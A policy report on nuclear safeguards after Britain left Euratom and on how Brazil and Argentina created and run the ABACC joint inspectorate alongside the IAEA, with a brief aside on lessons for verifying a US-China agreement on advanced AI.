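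Britain then had to build its own system of accounting for nuclear material, which almost every other country with nuclear plants already had. Euratom had kept these accounts for Britain, as the UK government's *Nuclear Safeguards Bill Fact Sheet* (2018) acknowledged. The job went to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which already regulated safety and security at nuclear sites. Parliament passed the Nuclear Safeguards Act in June 2018, and detailed regulations followed in 2019. ONR had to recruit and train safeguards inspectors and obtain a computer system to process operators' reports. It awarded the contract for the system in May 2018. The system was due to be working by the end of that year, so that it could run alongside Euratom's before taking over.

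Britain also had to replace its agreements with the IAEA, because Euratom was a party to them. It signed a new voluntary offer agreement and Additional Protocol on 7 June 2018. These kept the scope of the old ones, including the exclusions for national security.

The supply agreements were more urgent for industry. The United States, Canada, Australia and Japan had made theirs with Euratom, so without replacements British companies risked losing access to foreign nuclear fuel and equipment. By March 2018, officials had held more than 50 meetings and calls with the four governments. The United States signed first, on 4 May, because its ratification takes longest, and Australia signed on 21 August.

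The government advanced ONR £4.63 million in 2018 to prepare. That July, the business and energy ministry (BEIS) estimated in its impact assessment, *Nuclear Safeguards Regulations* (2018), that the new regime would have a net cost of between £29 million and £35 million in present value, a modest sum for an industry the size of Britain's. Time was a bigger problem. The original deadline was March 2019, but a transition period allowed Euratom's inspectors to carry on until the end of 2020, almost four years after May's letter.

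The British government initially told the IAEA that its new safeguards system would be "equivalent in effectiveness and coverage" to Euratom's, and the draft withdrawal agreement of November 2018 required much the same. But *The changing landscape of non-proliferation and the EU* (2019), a report for the Swedish nuclear regulator SSM, predicted that safeguards in Britain would be scaled down after it left Euratom. The report still considered a complete exit better for both sides than the legally possible alternative of Britain staying in Euratom while leaving the EU.

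### Inspection in Britain since 2020

The Swedish report appears to have been right about the amount of inspection. ONR's *Safeguards Annual Report 2025* records 20 on-site inspections, down from 26 the year before. Euratom carried out 220 in 2014. The figures are not strictly comparable, because ONR also checks every accounting report that operators submit and carried out eleven assessments of their designs and accounting plans in 2025. Less material is also being moved since reprocessing at Sellafield ended in 2022. But these differences are unlikely to explain all of the elevenfold drop.

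The work has also changed. Euratom's inspectors took samples and made their own measurements, whereas ONR's inspections, as it describes them, mostly check whether operators keep proper records, do their stocktaking on time and run their measurement systems well. ONR rated 18 of the 20 inspections in 2025 satisfactory and asked for improvements after the other two. This may be a sensible way to regulate companies that have no wish to cheat, but it would be less useful against a government that did, because ONR is a British public body enforcing British law.

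The government had set out this objection itself in its 2017 factsheet, calling it a fundamental principle that "verification is independent of the country, and is performed by international inspectorates". That now holds for only a few British plants. In 2025 the IAEA made 31 inspections at four facilities on two sites, more than ONR made in the whole country. But Britain has 67 material balance areas and more than 130 smaller users. Most of these no longer receive regular visits from inspectors working for a body outside Britain.

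When Britain left Euratom, it and the remaining members stopped taking part in inspections of each other's plants. In 1989, 16 of Euratom's inspectors were British, according to Hansard's *Euratom Safeguards Inspectors*. Britain's European neighbours still receive reports on some material through ONR under a cooperation agreement, but they no longer share inspectors with Britain who can check those reports against the material in storage. ONR is also more involved in the government's defence plans than Euratom was. It advises on safeguards for the nuclear-powered submarines that Britain, Australia and the United States are developing, and works with Ministry of Defence officials on a nuclear fuels programme.

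The IAEA told Britain that it was satisfied with how ONR was meeting the country's obligations. The two are still working through differences between the records at British sites and the reports the agency receives, which ONR attributes to different reporting formats. A plant to repackage and treat Britain's plutonium is due to start up at Sellafield in 2028. The IAEA is then due to begin safeguarding the store that receives the finished cans, so that the same quantity of plutonium stays under its safeguards.

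The United States and the other main suppliers all signed new agreements with Britain before anyone had seen its new system at work. They were apparently content with an IAEA agreement and a competent national regulator, perhaps because the stakes were low. Britain already had nuclear weapons and military material, so few governments feared that it would take more from its power industry. If a country without nuclear weapons had replaced Euratom's inspectors with its own officials, its neighbours would have reacted very differently.

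### How far other powers could copy this

For decades, France and Britain let foreign officials inspect sensitive civil plants while they maintained nuclear arsenals, in Britain's case with military material on the same site. A state with secrets can evidently accept intensive inspection of some of its activities, as long as it decides which ones. Neither country had to open the same plants to a worldwide body, since most of the inspectors came from Euratom, to which both belonged.

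The inspections could not show how much military nuclear material either country had, and they did not need to, because no treaty limited British or French arsenals. Euratom could account for all the civil plutonium at Sellafield without learning how many warheads Britain had. An agreement between the United States and China on their most powerful AI systems would probably have to limit military systems too, or each side would suspect the other of moving forbidden work into military programs. With an exemption like Article 84, inspectors would see only the civil companies, not the systems that the other side feared most. The arrangement is better suited to verifying a narrower promise, such as that equipment sold for civil use stays in civil use.

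France and Britain's acceptance of inspectors also depended on who sent them. Both countries were allies of the other members and wanted access to a common market, and Britain dropped the inspections when it decided to leave that market. The United States and China have no comparable shared institution. The United States listed all its civil plants as open to IAEA inspection. China has been cautious about access and has opened plants when a supplier made inspection a condition, which suggests that it would want something concrete in return for admitting American inspectors.

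## Why Brazil and Argentina agreed to inspect each other

France and Britain let in inspectors sent by their allies, but Brazil and Argentina were rivals whose armed forces had prepared for war against each other. Argentine planners even wanted to keep the provinces along the Brazilian border without bridges and roads that an invading army could use. Yet in 1991 the two countries founded a joint inspectorate, ABACC. Their governments had rejected or set aside several other schemes since 1974, and their reasons help to show whom they wanted inspection to convince.

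Much of the evidence comes from *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* (Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler, 2015), the record of a 2012 conference in Rio de Janeiro. Historians there questioned retired diplomats and nuclear officials from both countries, who had declassified documents in front of them. The editors warn that the participants tended to remember the cooperation as smoother than the documents show. The participants had a reason to describe it that way, because both countries' diplomats cite its success to argue against more intrusive outside inspection.

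### A shared grievance and a quarrel over water

Brazil and Argentina objected to the same nuclear rules. Both abstained when the United Nations General Assembly approved the NPT in June 1968, and they regarded the treaty as discriminatory because it let five countries keep nuclear weapons and subjected everyone else to inspection. Their diplomats had worked together on the Treaty of Tlatelolco of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America, but neither country let it take effect on its own territory at the time. Each also claimed a right to "peaceful nuclear explosions" for civil engineering, such as digging canals. This made foreign governments suspicious, because the same devices could be used as weapons.

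The grievance did not bring them together at first, because they were quarrelling over the Paraná river from 1967 to 1979. Brazil and Paraguay planned the Itaipu dam a few kilometres upstream of the Argentine border. Argentina feared that Itaipu would leave too little water for Corpus, a dam it planned to build with Paraguay further downstream.

Nuclear engineers kept in touch in the meantime. According to *"A verification cotton" between crystals* (2025), a study of archives in Argentina, Brazil and Germany, Jorge Cosentino, director of Argentina's Atucha nuclear plant, received Brazilian visitors in 1973 and 1974. He told them that the two countries could learn from each other, since Argentina had chosen reactors that run on natural uranium and Brazil preferred enriched uranium. He also argued that cooperation would show the world that neither was building a bomb.

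Brazil's foreign minister made the same case in a memorandum to President Ernesto Geisel, a general in the military government. Geisel wrote on it that cooperation would have to wait until the two countries had settled their pending issues, including Itaipu. Officials drafted a bilateral nuclear agreement four times between 1967 and 1979, three times on Brazil's initiative and once on Argentina's, but no draft led to an agreement while the quarrel lasted.

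### Two proposals from outside

The first plan for a regional inspectorate came from West Germany, which was negotiating to sell Brazil eight power reactors and the technology for the whole fuel cycle, including enrichment. In May 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive, and the main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree conditions for nuclear sales. A sale on this scale to a country outside the NPT was going to alarm the other exporters.

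That July, the West German ambassador Werner Ungerer suggested a South American organisation modelled on Euratom, and his delegation proposed the name SUDATOM. Brazil and Argentina would be its first members, and others could join later. It would inspect the region's plants at lower cost than inspectors sent from elsewhere could, and it might even run shared enrichment and reprocessing plants. Ungerer hoped that other regions would copy the model and that West Germany would become a major supplier to them.

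The Brazilian negotiators were not persuaded, and in 1976 Brazil instead signed an agreement that gave the IAEA full access to every facility built under the German deal. Brazil was already wary of outside inspectors, but it preferred them at these plants to a body that would have included Argentines. The agreement did not give the IAEA the right to inspect plants that Brazil developed on its own.

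Three years after SUDATOM, Paul Findley, a Republican congressman from Illinois, proposed a simpler plan: Brazil and Argentina would renounce nuclear explosives without joining the NPT, and each would let the other monitor its plants on site. He travelled to both capitals in August 1977 and published the plan in the Washington Post in September. That month he also presented it to Argentina's president, Jorge Videla, and Brazil's vice-president, who were in Washington for the signing of the Panama Canal treaties.

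The Brazilian foreign ministry dismissed the plan as the initiative of a private citizen. Argentine officials thought it would reduce foreign pressure on their nuclear programme and ease tensions with Canada, a major nuclear partner that had tightened its export conditions after the Indian test. President Jimmy Carter's administration, like the Brazilian ministry, was sceptical. But as American officials found that pressure was not working, they came to think that mutual inspection might be enough, according to Mallea and colleagues.

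Argentina may have been keener than Brazil because it had less to lose. Roberto Ornstein, who headed international affairs at Argentina's nuclear energy commission, told the Rio conference that his country was as much as ten years ahead of Brazil in the early stages. Argentine officials believed Brazil would not be comfortable negotiating until it had caught up. In 1977, Findley's plan appealed to Buenos Aires mainly because it might reassure foreign suppliers.

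### From the dam settlement to the enrichment plants

At first, American pressure had the opposite of its intended effect. A 1978 law stopped US nuclear exports to countries that had not placed all their nuclear activities under safeguards. Argentina needed American enriched uranium to fuel a research reactor it had sold to Peru, and the Carter administration suspended the supply. Argentina began secretly building an enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia. From 1979, Brazil's army, navy and air force each started a secret nuclear programme, partly funded by exchanging uranium concentrate for Iraqi oil. None of these programmes was under IAEA safeguards.

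The dam dispute ended in October 1979, when Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay agreed on water levels that allowed both projects to go ahead. Seven months later Brazil's president, General João Figueiredo, visited Buenos Aires, the first Brazilian head of state to do so since 1935. He and Videla signed the first nuclear cooperation agreement between the two countries. It did not provide for inspections or commit either country to forgo nuclear explosives.

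The 1982 war between Argentina and Britain over the Falkland Islands (Malvinas in Argentina) drew Argentina and Brazil closer. Brazil did not endorse the invasion, but it supported Argentina's claim to the islands. It gave the Argentine navy logistical help, made it harder for British warships to refuel on the Brazilian coast, and represented Argentine interests in London. The United States, which both countries had regarded as bound to defend the hemisphere, backed Britain. A British nuclear-powered submarine sank the Argentine cruiser General Belgrano. Military planners in Argentina and Brazil began to worry more about powers from outside the continent than about each other.

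This goodwill was tested in November 1983, when Argentina's outgoing military government announced that it could enrich uranium. It had sent Figueiredo a letter beforehand, which the Brazilian newspaper Folha de São Paulo obtained. After the announcement, the paper reported on its front page that Argentina could now build a bomb. The Brazilian government reacted more calmly. A diplomat at its embassy in Buenos Aires had studied the power supply around the enrichment site at Pilcaniyeu, where electric compressors pumped the uranium gas, and concluded that there was too little electricity to enrich uranium on a significant scale. Brazil's nuclear establishment still stepped up its own enrichment work.

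In 1984 the Brazilian diplomat Roberto Abdenur unofficially suggested that Brazil and Argentina both renounce nuclear explosions. Argentina agreed, but the Brazilian foreign ministry could not win support for the idea elsewhere in the government and had to withdraw it. In early 1985 Raúl Alfonsín, Argentina's first civilian president after the dictatorship, raised the idea of mutual inspections with Brazil's incoming leaders. In May his foreign minister formally proposed a system of bilateral control that would be independent of the IAEA but credible enough to satisfy it.

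Alfonsín wanted to give the outside world sufficient guarantees without joining the NPT. The Brazilian ambassador Rubens Barbosa thought the arrangement would also lend legitimacy to the part of Argentina's nuclear programme that was outside safeguards. Brazil turned down the inspections. When Alfonsín met President José Sarney at Foz do Iguaçu in November 1985, the Argentine side tried again to get "bilateral safeguards" into the text. The Brazilians refused again but agreed to a joint working group.

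Sarney was politically weak. Congress had chosen him as vice-president, and he became president because the president-elect, Tancredo Neves, died. Brazil's generals were still negotiating their withdrawal from politics, while Argentina's had lost a war and much of their authority. In September 1985 a Brazilian newspaper quoted a senior general, Leônidas Gonçalves, as being in favour of building nuclear weapons. A month later, Brazilian military aircraft twice left their planned routes to fly over Pilcaniyeu. When Alfonsín arrived at Foz do Iguaçu, he asked to visit the Itaipu dam with Sarney, to show that Argentina considered the old quarrel over.

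In 1986, an Argentine proposal revived the name SUDATOM. Argentine officials wanted to prevent a Brazilian bomb, which former military ministers had said would be ready by 1990, and to prepare both countries to accept the Treaty of Tlatelolco in full. Then, in August, Folha de São Paulo reported that the Brazilian air force had drilled shafts for nuclear tests at Serra do Cachimbo, in the Amazon. The Brazilian government told Argentina in an informal note that the shafts were for storing nuclear waste. Adolfo Saracho, who had run nuclear affairs at the Argentine foreign ministry, told the Rio conference that relations were good at the time and that his government did not ask for more.

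In 1990 Sarney's successor, Fernando Collor, went to Cachimbo and threw a symbolic spadeful of lime into a shaft, without repeating the waste-storage story. Inspections that count nuclear material can miss an empty test shaft, because it contains none. Argentina had to judge Brazil's intentions in other ways, and it continued the talks despite its doubts.

The presidents then began to visit each other's secret plants. Sarney went to Pilcaniyeu in July 1987, and the two leaders declared that they intended to end the secrecy around their programmes. Sarney invited Alfonsín in return, against the advice of Rex Nazareth, head of Brazil's nuclear energy commission, who feared demands for ever more openness. That September, before Brazil announced that it too could enrich uranium, Sarney sent his adviser Rubens Ricupero to tell Alfonsín in person. In April 1988 Alfonsín toured the Brazilian navy's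 enrichment plant at Iperó, near São Paulo. The working group became a permanent committee during that visit. In November Sarney visited the reprocessing plant at Ezeiza, near Buenos Aires, where Argentina intended to extract plutonium from spent fuel.

The presidents' visits were useful because each government acknowledged that its plants existed. A president on a tour could not have known whether a centrifuge hall was making reactor fuel or material for a bomb. The IAEA's weakness in Iraq was that its inspectors went only to the sites that Iraq had declared. Brazil and Argentina had disclosed their most sensitive plants before they had any inspectors to send there.

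Brazil's own breakthrough in enrichment also made it more willing to cooperate. Ricupero recalled that it was "as if we had tied the game", and that with neither country ahead it was easier to persuade the reluctant members of the Brazilian nuclear establishment to freeze the situation.

### Why a joint agency replaced mutual visits

Brazil and Argentina took the final steps under Collor and Carlos Menem, who succeeded Alfonsín in 1989. Experts from both countries' nuclear commissions and foreign ministries had spent about a year drafting the Common System, the shared rules for accounting for nuclear material. They expected each commission to inspect the other country's plants, much as Findley and Alfonsín had proposed.

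Collor and Menem adopted the Common System at Foz do Iguaçu in November 1990. That date comes from the chronology compiled by Mallea and colleagues and a list of joint declarations in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, though Marco Marzo, a Brazilian safeguards expert who later became ABACC's secretary, remembered the meeting being in December. According to the magazine's list, the declaration also began reciprocal inspections, opened negotiations with the IAEA for a joint safeguards agreement, and committed both countries to work towards bringing the Treaty of Tlatelolco fully into force.

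Marzo also recalled the presidents announcing at this meeting that they wanted an organisation to run the system, which surprised the experts who had drafted the system. The magazine's summary mentions a new agency only when describing the treaty of the following July, so the presidents may have expressed the wish without writing it into the declaration.

Brazil and Argentina made the change because of the trouble an anomaly could cause. Suppose an Argentine official finds less enriched uranium at a Brazilian plant than its books show. Such differences are common and usually have innocent causes. But he works for the Argentine government, and once he reports the finding, his ministers have to choose between accusing Brazil and keeping quiet about a possible bomb. If the press hears of it, the ministers may no longer be able to keep quiet. The Brazilian government would be tempted to find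 something wrong in Argentina in return.

In a joint agency, the same finding goes to technical staff from both countries, who can ask the operator for an explanation and measure the material again before any minister needs to take a position. These checks can resolve false alarms, but they could also delay a real one, particularly if the agency's staff dislike causing embarrassment. The founders evidently thought quarrels over innocent errors were the more likely danger, and they were probably right, given how little either government feared a bomb from the other.

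The two countries also wanted a buffer between themselves and the IAEA. Bernardino Campos, a former Brazilian naval officer and safeguards expert, compared the arrangement to cotton placed between two crystals, which are hard but break easily when they touch, and this is the source of the phrase "verification cotton". One worry was industrial espionage, because Brazil's programme depended on technology that it had struggled to develop and that other countries sold for profit. IAEA inspectors come from many countries, including some of those sellers. An Argentine inspector could learn secrets too, but Argentina had a reason to be discreet because its own sensitive plants were open to Brazilians.

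The two governments did not go as far as creating a regional body like Euratom. They kept their national nuclear commissions, which would train the inspectors, and did not open membership to other South American states. *"A verification cotton" between crystals* describes the new agency as a middle way between mutual visits and a body like Euratom.

In July 1991, in Guadalajara, Mexico, Brazil and Argentina signed the treaty that created ABACC. In it they gave up nuclear explosives of every kind, on the ground that nobody could tell a peaceful device from a military one. Both had defended the right to peaceful explosions for more than twenty years. Each gave up that right in return for the same promise from its neighbour, rather than by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five other countries keep their weapons. The Quadripartite Agreement, which added IAEA inspectors, followed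 in December.

### Which explanations fit the dates

Historians have attributed the agreement to democracy, friendships among scientists, pressure from nuclear suppliers and growing trade. Others think there was never much of a nuclear rivalry to overcome. The order of events counts against the simplest version of most of these explanations.

| Date | Step in nuclear relations | What else had changed |
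|---|---|---|
| May 1980 | First cooperation agreement, without inspections | Dam dispute settled seven months earlier; both governments still military |
| May 1985 | Argentina formally proposes bilateral control | Argentina civilian since 1983, Brazil for two months |
| July 1987 to November 1988 | Presidents visit secret plants | Brazil reaches enrichment in 1987 |
| November 1990 | Common System and reciprocal inspections | Collor and Menem in office; both elected on promises to revive the economy |
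| July 1991 | Treaty creates ABACC | Treaty for a South American common market signed in March |

Two generals signed the 1980 agreement, so democracy cannot explain how the cooperation began. It explains the opening of the secret plants much better. No such visits or inspections took place under military rule, and Argentina, whose armed forces had lost more power, pushed harder for them. The civilian presidents also had a domestic reason to open the plants, because each was trying to bring his generals under control. Yet Brazil was slow to accept inspections even under a civilian president. Participants in the Rio conference thought that Neves, who was more suspicious of Argentina than Sarney, would have moved even more slowly.

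The case for the scientists rests partly on interviews with two ABACC directors, one from each country, in *ABACC to the future* (Dunlap, 2022). They described trust that began among engineers and technicians and then spread to the politicians. The heads of the two nuclear commissions in the late 1970s did know each other well from the IAEA's Board, and technical exchanges were regular from 1977. But the engineers were already on good terms in 1974, when Geisel refused to go further, and it was the presidents who decided on a joint agency in 1990. Nor do scientists always favour restraint. Nicholas Wheeler, one of the organisers of the Rio conference, pointed out that in India and Pakistan they had pushed their governments towards the bomb. In South America, the engineers made it possible to write a common accounting system within a year once the politicians asked for one.

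Foreign restrictions in the 1970s drove Brazil and Argentina to enrich uranium in secret, but also gave them a common opponent. Later, in January 1984, an American diplomat told an Argentine colleague that nuclear relations would improve "substantially" if the two countries renounced nuclear explosives and adopted mutual inspections. Alfonsín formally proposed such inspections sixteen months later, although Argentine officials had liked the idea since 1977. The United States was also withholding advanced computers that Brazil's state oil company and universities wanted. For governments short of money and technology, a good reputation abroad mattered more by 1990 than it had in 1977.

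The weakest of these explanations is that trade had made the two economies too intertwined for conflict. Trade was modest before the countries' reconciliation and grew sevenfold in the five years after the nuclear agreement. The common market treaty came after the 1990 declaration, which had already settled the principle of inspection. Economic policy did matter, because finance ministries in both countries thought that the nuclear programmes were expensive and frightened off foreign investors, whom both presidents badly wanted by 1990.

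The remaining view is that there was no arms race to stop. Spektor (2015) argues in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina* that Brazilian officers who favoured a weapons programme were never dominant. The navy, which won the contest for money and control over the nuclear programme, argued for nuclear-powered submarines and against weapons. American intelligence also found no evidence of a Brazilian weapons programme in 1983. Mallea and colleagues conclude that neither country feared the other enough to start a race, even when each discovered the other's secret enrichment work.

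This is largely convincing, but it does not show that the outcome was inevitable. In 1984 Brazil's National Security Council listed nuclear explosives, supposedly for peaceful use, among the aims of the secret programme, and someone had funded the shafts at Cachimbo. Collor received a document from the armed forces in 1990 with plans for nuclear weapons, according to his science minister. Brazil and Argentina were also lucky that their technology was limited. Officials stayed calm about Pilcaniyeu partly because it was too small to matter, and nobody at the conference could say how officials would have reacted to an industrial-size plant.

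If neither country greatly feared the other, they needed inspections less to reassure each other than to reassure outsiders, who had seen both refuse to join the NPT and build secret plants. This may be why offers of inspections came up whenever foreign pressure was strong, from the Canadian restrictions of the 1970s to the search for investment in 1990.

### A fairer inspector or a way to delay the IAEA

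For most of the period, peer inspection was an alternative to IAEA inspection. The Argentine foreign ministry liked Findley's plan because it could deflect pressure, and Alfonsín's 1985 proposal would have kept the IAEA out of the most important plants. Brazil wanted even less inspection, and for years it resisted letting anyone inspect the plants it had built in secret.

Even so, both governments sincerely objected to the NPT's unequal duties. They had done so since 1968, under dictatorship and democracy, and with good reason. Peer inspection put the same duties on both partners, so a Brazilian admiral who would not open his centrifuge plant to officials from nuclear-armed countries could accept Argentines, because Brazilians would inspect Argentina's plants too.

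This did little to reassure the rest of the world. As the two countries grew friendlier in the 1980s, some observers in the United States and Western Europe began to fear that they would build a bomb together. In that case, Brazilian and Argentine inspectors would certify whatever suited both governments. Better inspections could not remove this suspicion as long as there were no inspectors from other countries.

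Until the late 1980s Brazil and Argentina used the idea of peer inspection mainly to hold off the IAEA, but from 1990 they used ABACC to let its inspectors in on terms they could defend at home. The Foz do Iguaçu declaration of that year launched reciprocal inspections and committed the two presidents to negotiate with the IAEA, eight months before ABACC existed. If they had wanted peer inspection only as a delaying tactic, they would have had little reason to set up a permanent agency just as they stopped delaying, or to keep funding it after Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. Both countries have since pointed to ABACC when refusing the Additional Protocol, so they still wanted to limit outside inspectors.

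## How ABACC inspects alongside the IAEA

ABACC began inspections in 1992, at first working mainly for Brazil and Argentina. The Quadripartite Agreement took effect in March 1994 and gave the IAEA the right to check all the nuclear material in both countries. Since then ABACC and the IAEA have worked in the same plants, as Euratom and the IAEA do in Europe, but ABACC is much smaller than Euratom and chooses its inspectors differently.

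### A small agency with borrowed inspectors

ABACC applies the Common System, the accounting rules that Brazilian and Argentine experts wrote in 1990. *30 years of ABACC*, by Marzo, Maceiras and three other members of the agency's staff, describes three levels of rules. The basic principles, such as the point at which uranium becomes subject to accounting, are in an annex to the 1991 treaty, and the two countries can change them only by amending the treaty. The detailed procedures for records, measurements and inspections are in a separate document that ABACC's commission can update. Each plant also has its own manual. The experts designed the 1990 version to match an older type of IAEA agreement, then rewrote it to match the IAEA's 1972 template once the two governments had decided to accept comprehensive safeguards.

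The commission sets guidelines and supervises the agency. In 2022 each country's two members were an official from its foreign ministry and one from its nuclear authority, according to Dunlap. The secretariat below the commission has twelve officers, six from each country. A Brazilian and an Argentine head it and swap the posts of secretary and deputy every year. Most of the other officers also work in pairs, one from each country, on accounting, operations, planning and equipment. An Argentine who wanted to hide something in his country's accounts would have to get it past the Brazilian who also handles them.

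Each country nominates inspectors who work in its nuclear industry, the commission appoints them, and the secretariat calls them in for particular missions rather than employing them as permanent staff. ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists 53 Brazilian and 47 Argentine inspectors, of whom ABACC used 27 Brazilians and 28 Argentines that year. Inspectors from each country visit the other's plants. In 2009, according to the news agency IPS, Brazilians made 58 visits to Argentine facilities and Argentines made 60 to Brazilian ones.

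ABACC inspectors come from the country that cheating would endanger, as they would under direct mutual inspection, whereas Euratom relies on permanent officials of many nationalities. The drawback is that ABACC inspectors return to an industry that cooperates with the one they have just inspected, and their employers may value that cooperation more than a thorough inspection.

ABACC's *Messages from the Secretaries* attributes the agency's international credibility partly to its independence in carrying out inspections. The secretariat plans the inspections and draws its own conclusions, but it depends on the two governments for its inspectors, money and laboratories. Samples from Brazil may be analysed in Argentina, and vice versa. Each country pays half of the budget, although Brazil's economy is much larger. The annual report does not state the amount, but Dunlap put it at about $5 million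 a year in 2022.

The table compares 2020, when the pandemic restricted travel, with the two most recent years. The 2020 figures come from Marzo and colleagues and from Dunlap, and the 2025 figures come from ABACC's website.

| ABACC's work | 2020 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 114 | 112 | 119 |
| Visits to check plant designs | 70 | 61 | – |
| Inspector-days, with preparation and reporting | 889 | about 1,200 | – |
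| Inspector-days at the plants only | – | 543 | – |
| Facilities | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| ABACC surveillance cameras | 34 | 47 | 45 |
| Samples of nuclear material | 34 | 49 | 45 |

The 2020 figure of 889 includes preparation and report-writing as well as time at the plants, so it is probably comparable with what ABACC called "availability" in 2024, about 1,200 days, and not with the 543 days of inspection effort. From April to September 2024, ABACC's inspectors had to be present almost continuously while Brazil moved spent fuel from its Angra 2 power plant to a dry store, so the rise since 2020 does not mean that ABACC has become much stricter.

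The work is also split less evenly between the two countries than the visits are. Argentina has 50 of the facilities and Brazil 25, but in 2024 ABACC spent 387 of its 543 inspector-days in Brazil, and 15 of the 17 unannounced inspections were there. The fuel transfer accounts for some of this difference. Brazil also has three enrichment facilities to Argentina's two, and these need closer attention than laboratories or storage sites.

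In 2025 ABACC had 4,780 significant quantities of nuclear material under its control. The total includes natural and low-enriched uranium and the plutonium in spent fuel, none of which a weapon designer could use without further processing, so it does not represent thousands of usable bombs. The stock keeps growing. In ABACC's first thirty years the two countries' uranium stock tripled and their plutonium stock grew fivefold, while the number of officers stayed the same.

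### From the plant to the commission

An inspection begins at ABACC's headquarters in Rio de Janeiro. The operations staff tell the inspectors which areas they will visit, whether the plant is running and which discrepancies from earlier visits remain unresolved. The accounting staff give them working papers prepared from the plant's reports, which list the stock at the last inspection and every change since. The inspectors then agree on a sampling plan and collect their seals, flasks and instruments.

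At the plant they check the operator's records and material against these papers and test the operator's measuring equipment. In 2024 ABACC's inspectors took 1,581 measurements with portable instruments and 56 environmental samples, which a laboratory checks for uranium particles.

The inspectors make the first assessment. Their report must cover what they found, whether the inspection method suited the plant and what the agency should do about any discrepancy. Marzo and colleagues explain that these reports must be very detailed because the inspectors are not permanent staff and someone else may have to follow up. The secretariat then makes its own assessment and notifies the national authority of the conclusions.

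Staff pursue every discrepancy, but how urgently depends on the material and the plant. A weighing error in a store of natural uranium can wait longer than a missing cylinder at an enrichment plant. If staff cannot explain a discrepancy, it may become an anomaly, which the secretariat must report to the commission. The commission informs the country concerned. If the commission finds that a country has broken the treaty, it must inform both governments, and the offending country must correct the breach.

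Who learns of a problem depends partly on whether it is an anomaly or a breach. Argentina's government does not receive formal notice of every anomaly in Brazil, but it usually hears of them because two of the four commissioners are Argentine. There is no procedure for informing the public or any third government until the matter reaches the IAEA.

### What the Quadripartite Agreement requires

The Quadripartite Agreement is roughly ABACC's equivalent of Euratom's 1973 agreement. Its text, in the Centre for International Law's *Agreement between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991), requires Brazil and Argentina to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all nuclear activities, wherever they control it. ABACC must apply its own safeguards and cooperate with the IAEA. The IAEA must verify ABACC's findings with its own measurements, as it does with Euratom's.

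ABACC checks that the two countries keep their promises to each other, while the IAEA must establish that neither has diverted material to nuclear explosives. In practice the two tasks overlap almost completely, since both depend on measuring the same uranium and plutonium. A protocol to the agreement requires the agencies to reach their own conclusions but to work together wherever they can.

Most of the information passes through ABACC. It collects plant designs and accounting reports from Argentina and Brazil, checks them and sends the IAEA a monthly report on changes in stocks of nuclear material. It must also give the IAEA the reports of all its inspections under the agreement. The IAEA tells ABACC the results of its own inspections and its conclusions. Argentine officials can therefore learn through ABACC what the IAEA found in Brazil, which the IAEA's confidentiality rules would otherwise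 prevent.

ABACC and the IAEA plan their inspections together to save effort, and the IAEA must take ABACC's work into account when it decides how often to visit and for how long. Inspectors from both agencies sample the same randomly chosen items at the same time. Each agency can then have its own sample analysed, but both will miss a false item that was not chosen.

The two countries, ABACC and the IAEA are supposed to meet in a Liaison Committee at least once a year to settle practical problems. ENULA's *La ARN coordinó la 23° Reunión del Comité de Enlace* (2025) reports that the 23rd meeting took place in Buenos Aires on 17 October 2025. The agreement had been in force for 31 years by then, so the committee has evidently skipped some years.

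The agreement also limits what the IAEA can see. On routine visits, its inspectors may read a plant's records but may go only to "strategic points" that ABACC, the IAEA and the country have specified for that plant. They normally give at least 24 hours' notice for plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, and a week's notice for most others, although some routine inspections may be unannounced. Sensitive design documents can stay on the country's premises, as under the 1972 template, or on ABACC's. To see more than this, the IAEA needs the agreement of both the country and ABACC.

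Under the Quadripartite Agreement, Brazil must arrange "special procedures" with the IAEA for the fuel in its planned nuclear-powered submarine while that fuel is in use. The 1972 template instead lets a state take such material out of safeguards. Brazil must tell the IAEA the total quantity and composition of the material, but the IAEA has no right to approve the submarine or learn its secrets.

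### If one partner cheats or obstructs

If ABACC found that Brazil could not account for a large amount of enriched uranium, its commission could tell both governments. If Brazil did not correct the breach, the 1991 treaty would allow Argentina to suspend or end the agreement and to notify the heads of the United Nations and the Organization of American States. ABACC could not put the operator under administration, as the European Commission can.

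The Quadripartite Agreement also requires ABACC to send the IAEA a special report "without delay" if it believes that a loss of material above an agreed limit has or may have occurred, or if a change to a container or building has made it possible to remove material without permission. Argentina and Brazil therefore have no right to deal with a serious loss privately. But the agreement doesn't specify who inside ABACC decides that a loss may have occurred, and a secretariat that wanted to be discreet could delay the report for some time while it looked for an innocent explanation.

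The IAEA can request a special inspection without waiting for ABACC if ABACC's information is inadequate. If Brazil or ABACC refuses access, either side can take the dispute to a five-member arbitral tribunal. Brazil, Argentina and ABACC jointly choose two members, the IAEA chooses two, and those four elect the chair. Arbitration could take months, so the IAEA's Board can demand urgent action before the tribunal rules. The Board also keeps its usual power to report a country that the agency is unable to verify, and arbitrators cannot review its finding.

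The Quadripartite Agreement remains in force only while Brazil and Argentina are parties to their bilateral treaty. If Argentina responded to Brazilian cheating by ending that treaty, it could also end the agreement under which the IAEA inspects Brazil, just when Argentina needed outside help. Both countries have since joined the NPT, which separately obliges them to accept IAEA safeguards, so the legal duty would survive. But inspections might be interrupted while diplomats argued about a replacement agreement. Argentina would do better to keep the treaty and take the matter to the IAEA's Board.

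### Early doubts and shared cameras

Some IAEA officials were sceptical about ABACC at first, and they had good reasons. When the IAEA signed the agreement in December 1991, ABACC had not carried out a single inspection. Argentina and Brazil had kept enrichment plants secret only a few years earlier. ABACC's inspectors would be on loan from the nuclear industry, under a commission with no outside members. The IAEA was also trying to stop duplicating Euratom's work in Europe, and a second regional partner might create the same problem.

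The agreement allowed for these doubts by making the IAEA's cooperation with ABACC depend on ABACC's performance, whereas Euratom could demand such cooperation from the start. The IAEA has to take account of the "technical effectiveness" of the Common System, and it must treat ABACC as well as it treats regional bodies of comparable effectiveness and independence. The two agencies later agreed on guidelines for coordinating inspections, which they revise as ABACC's abilities and circumstances change.

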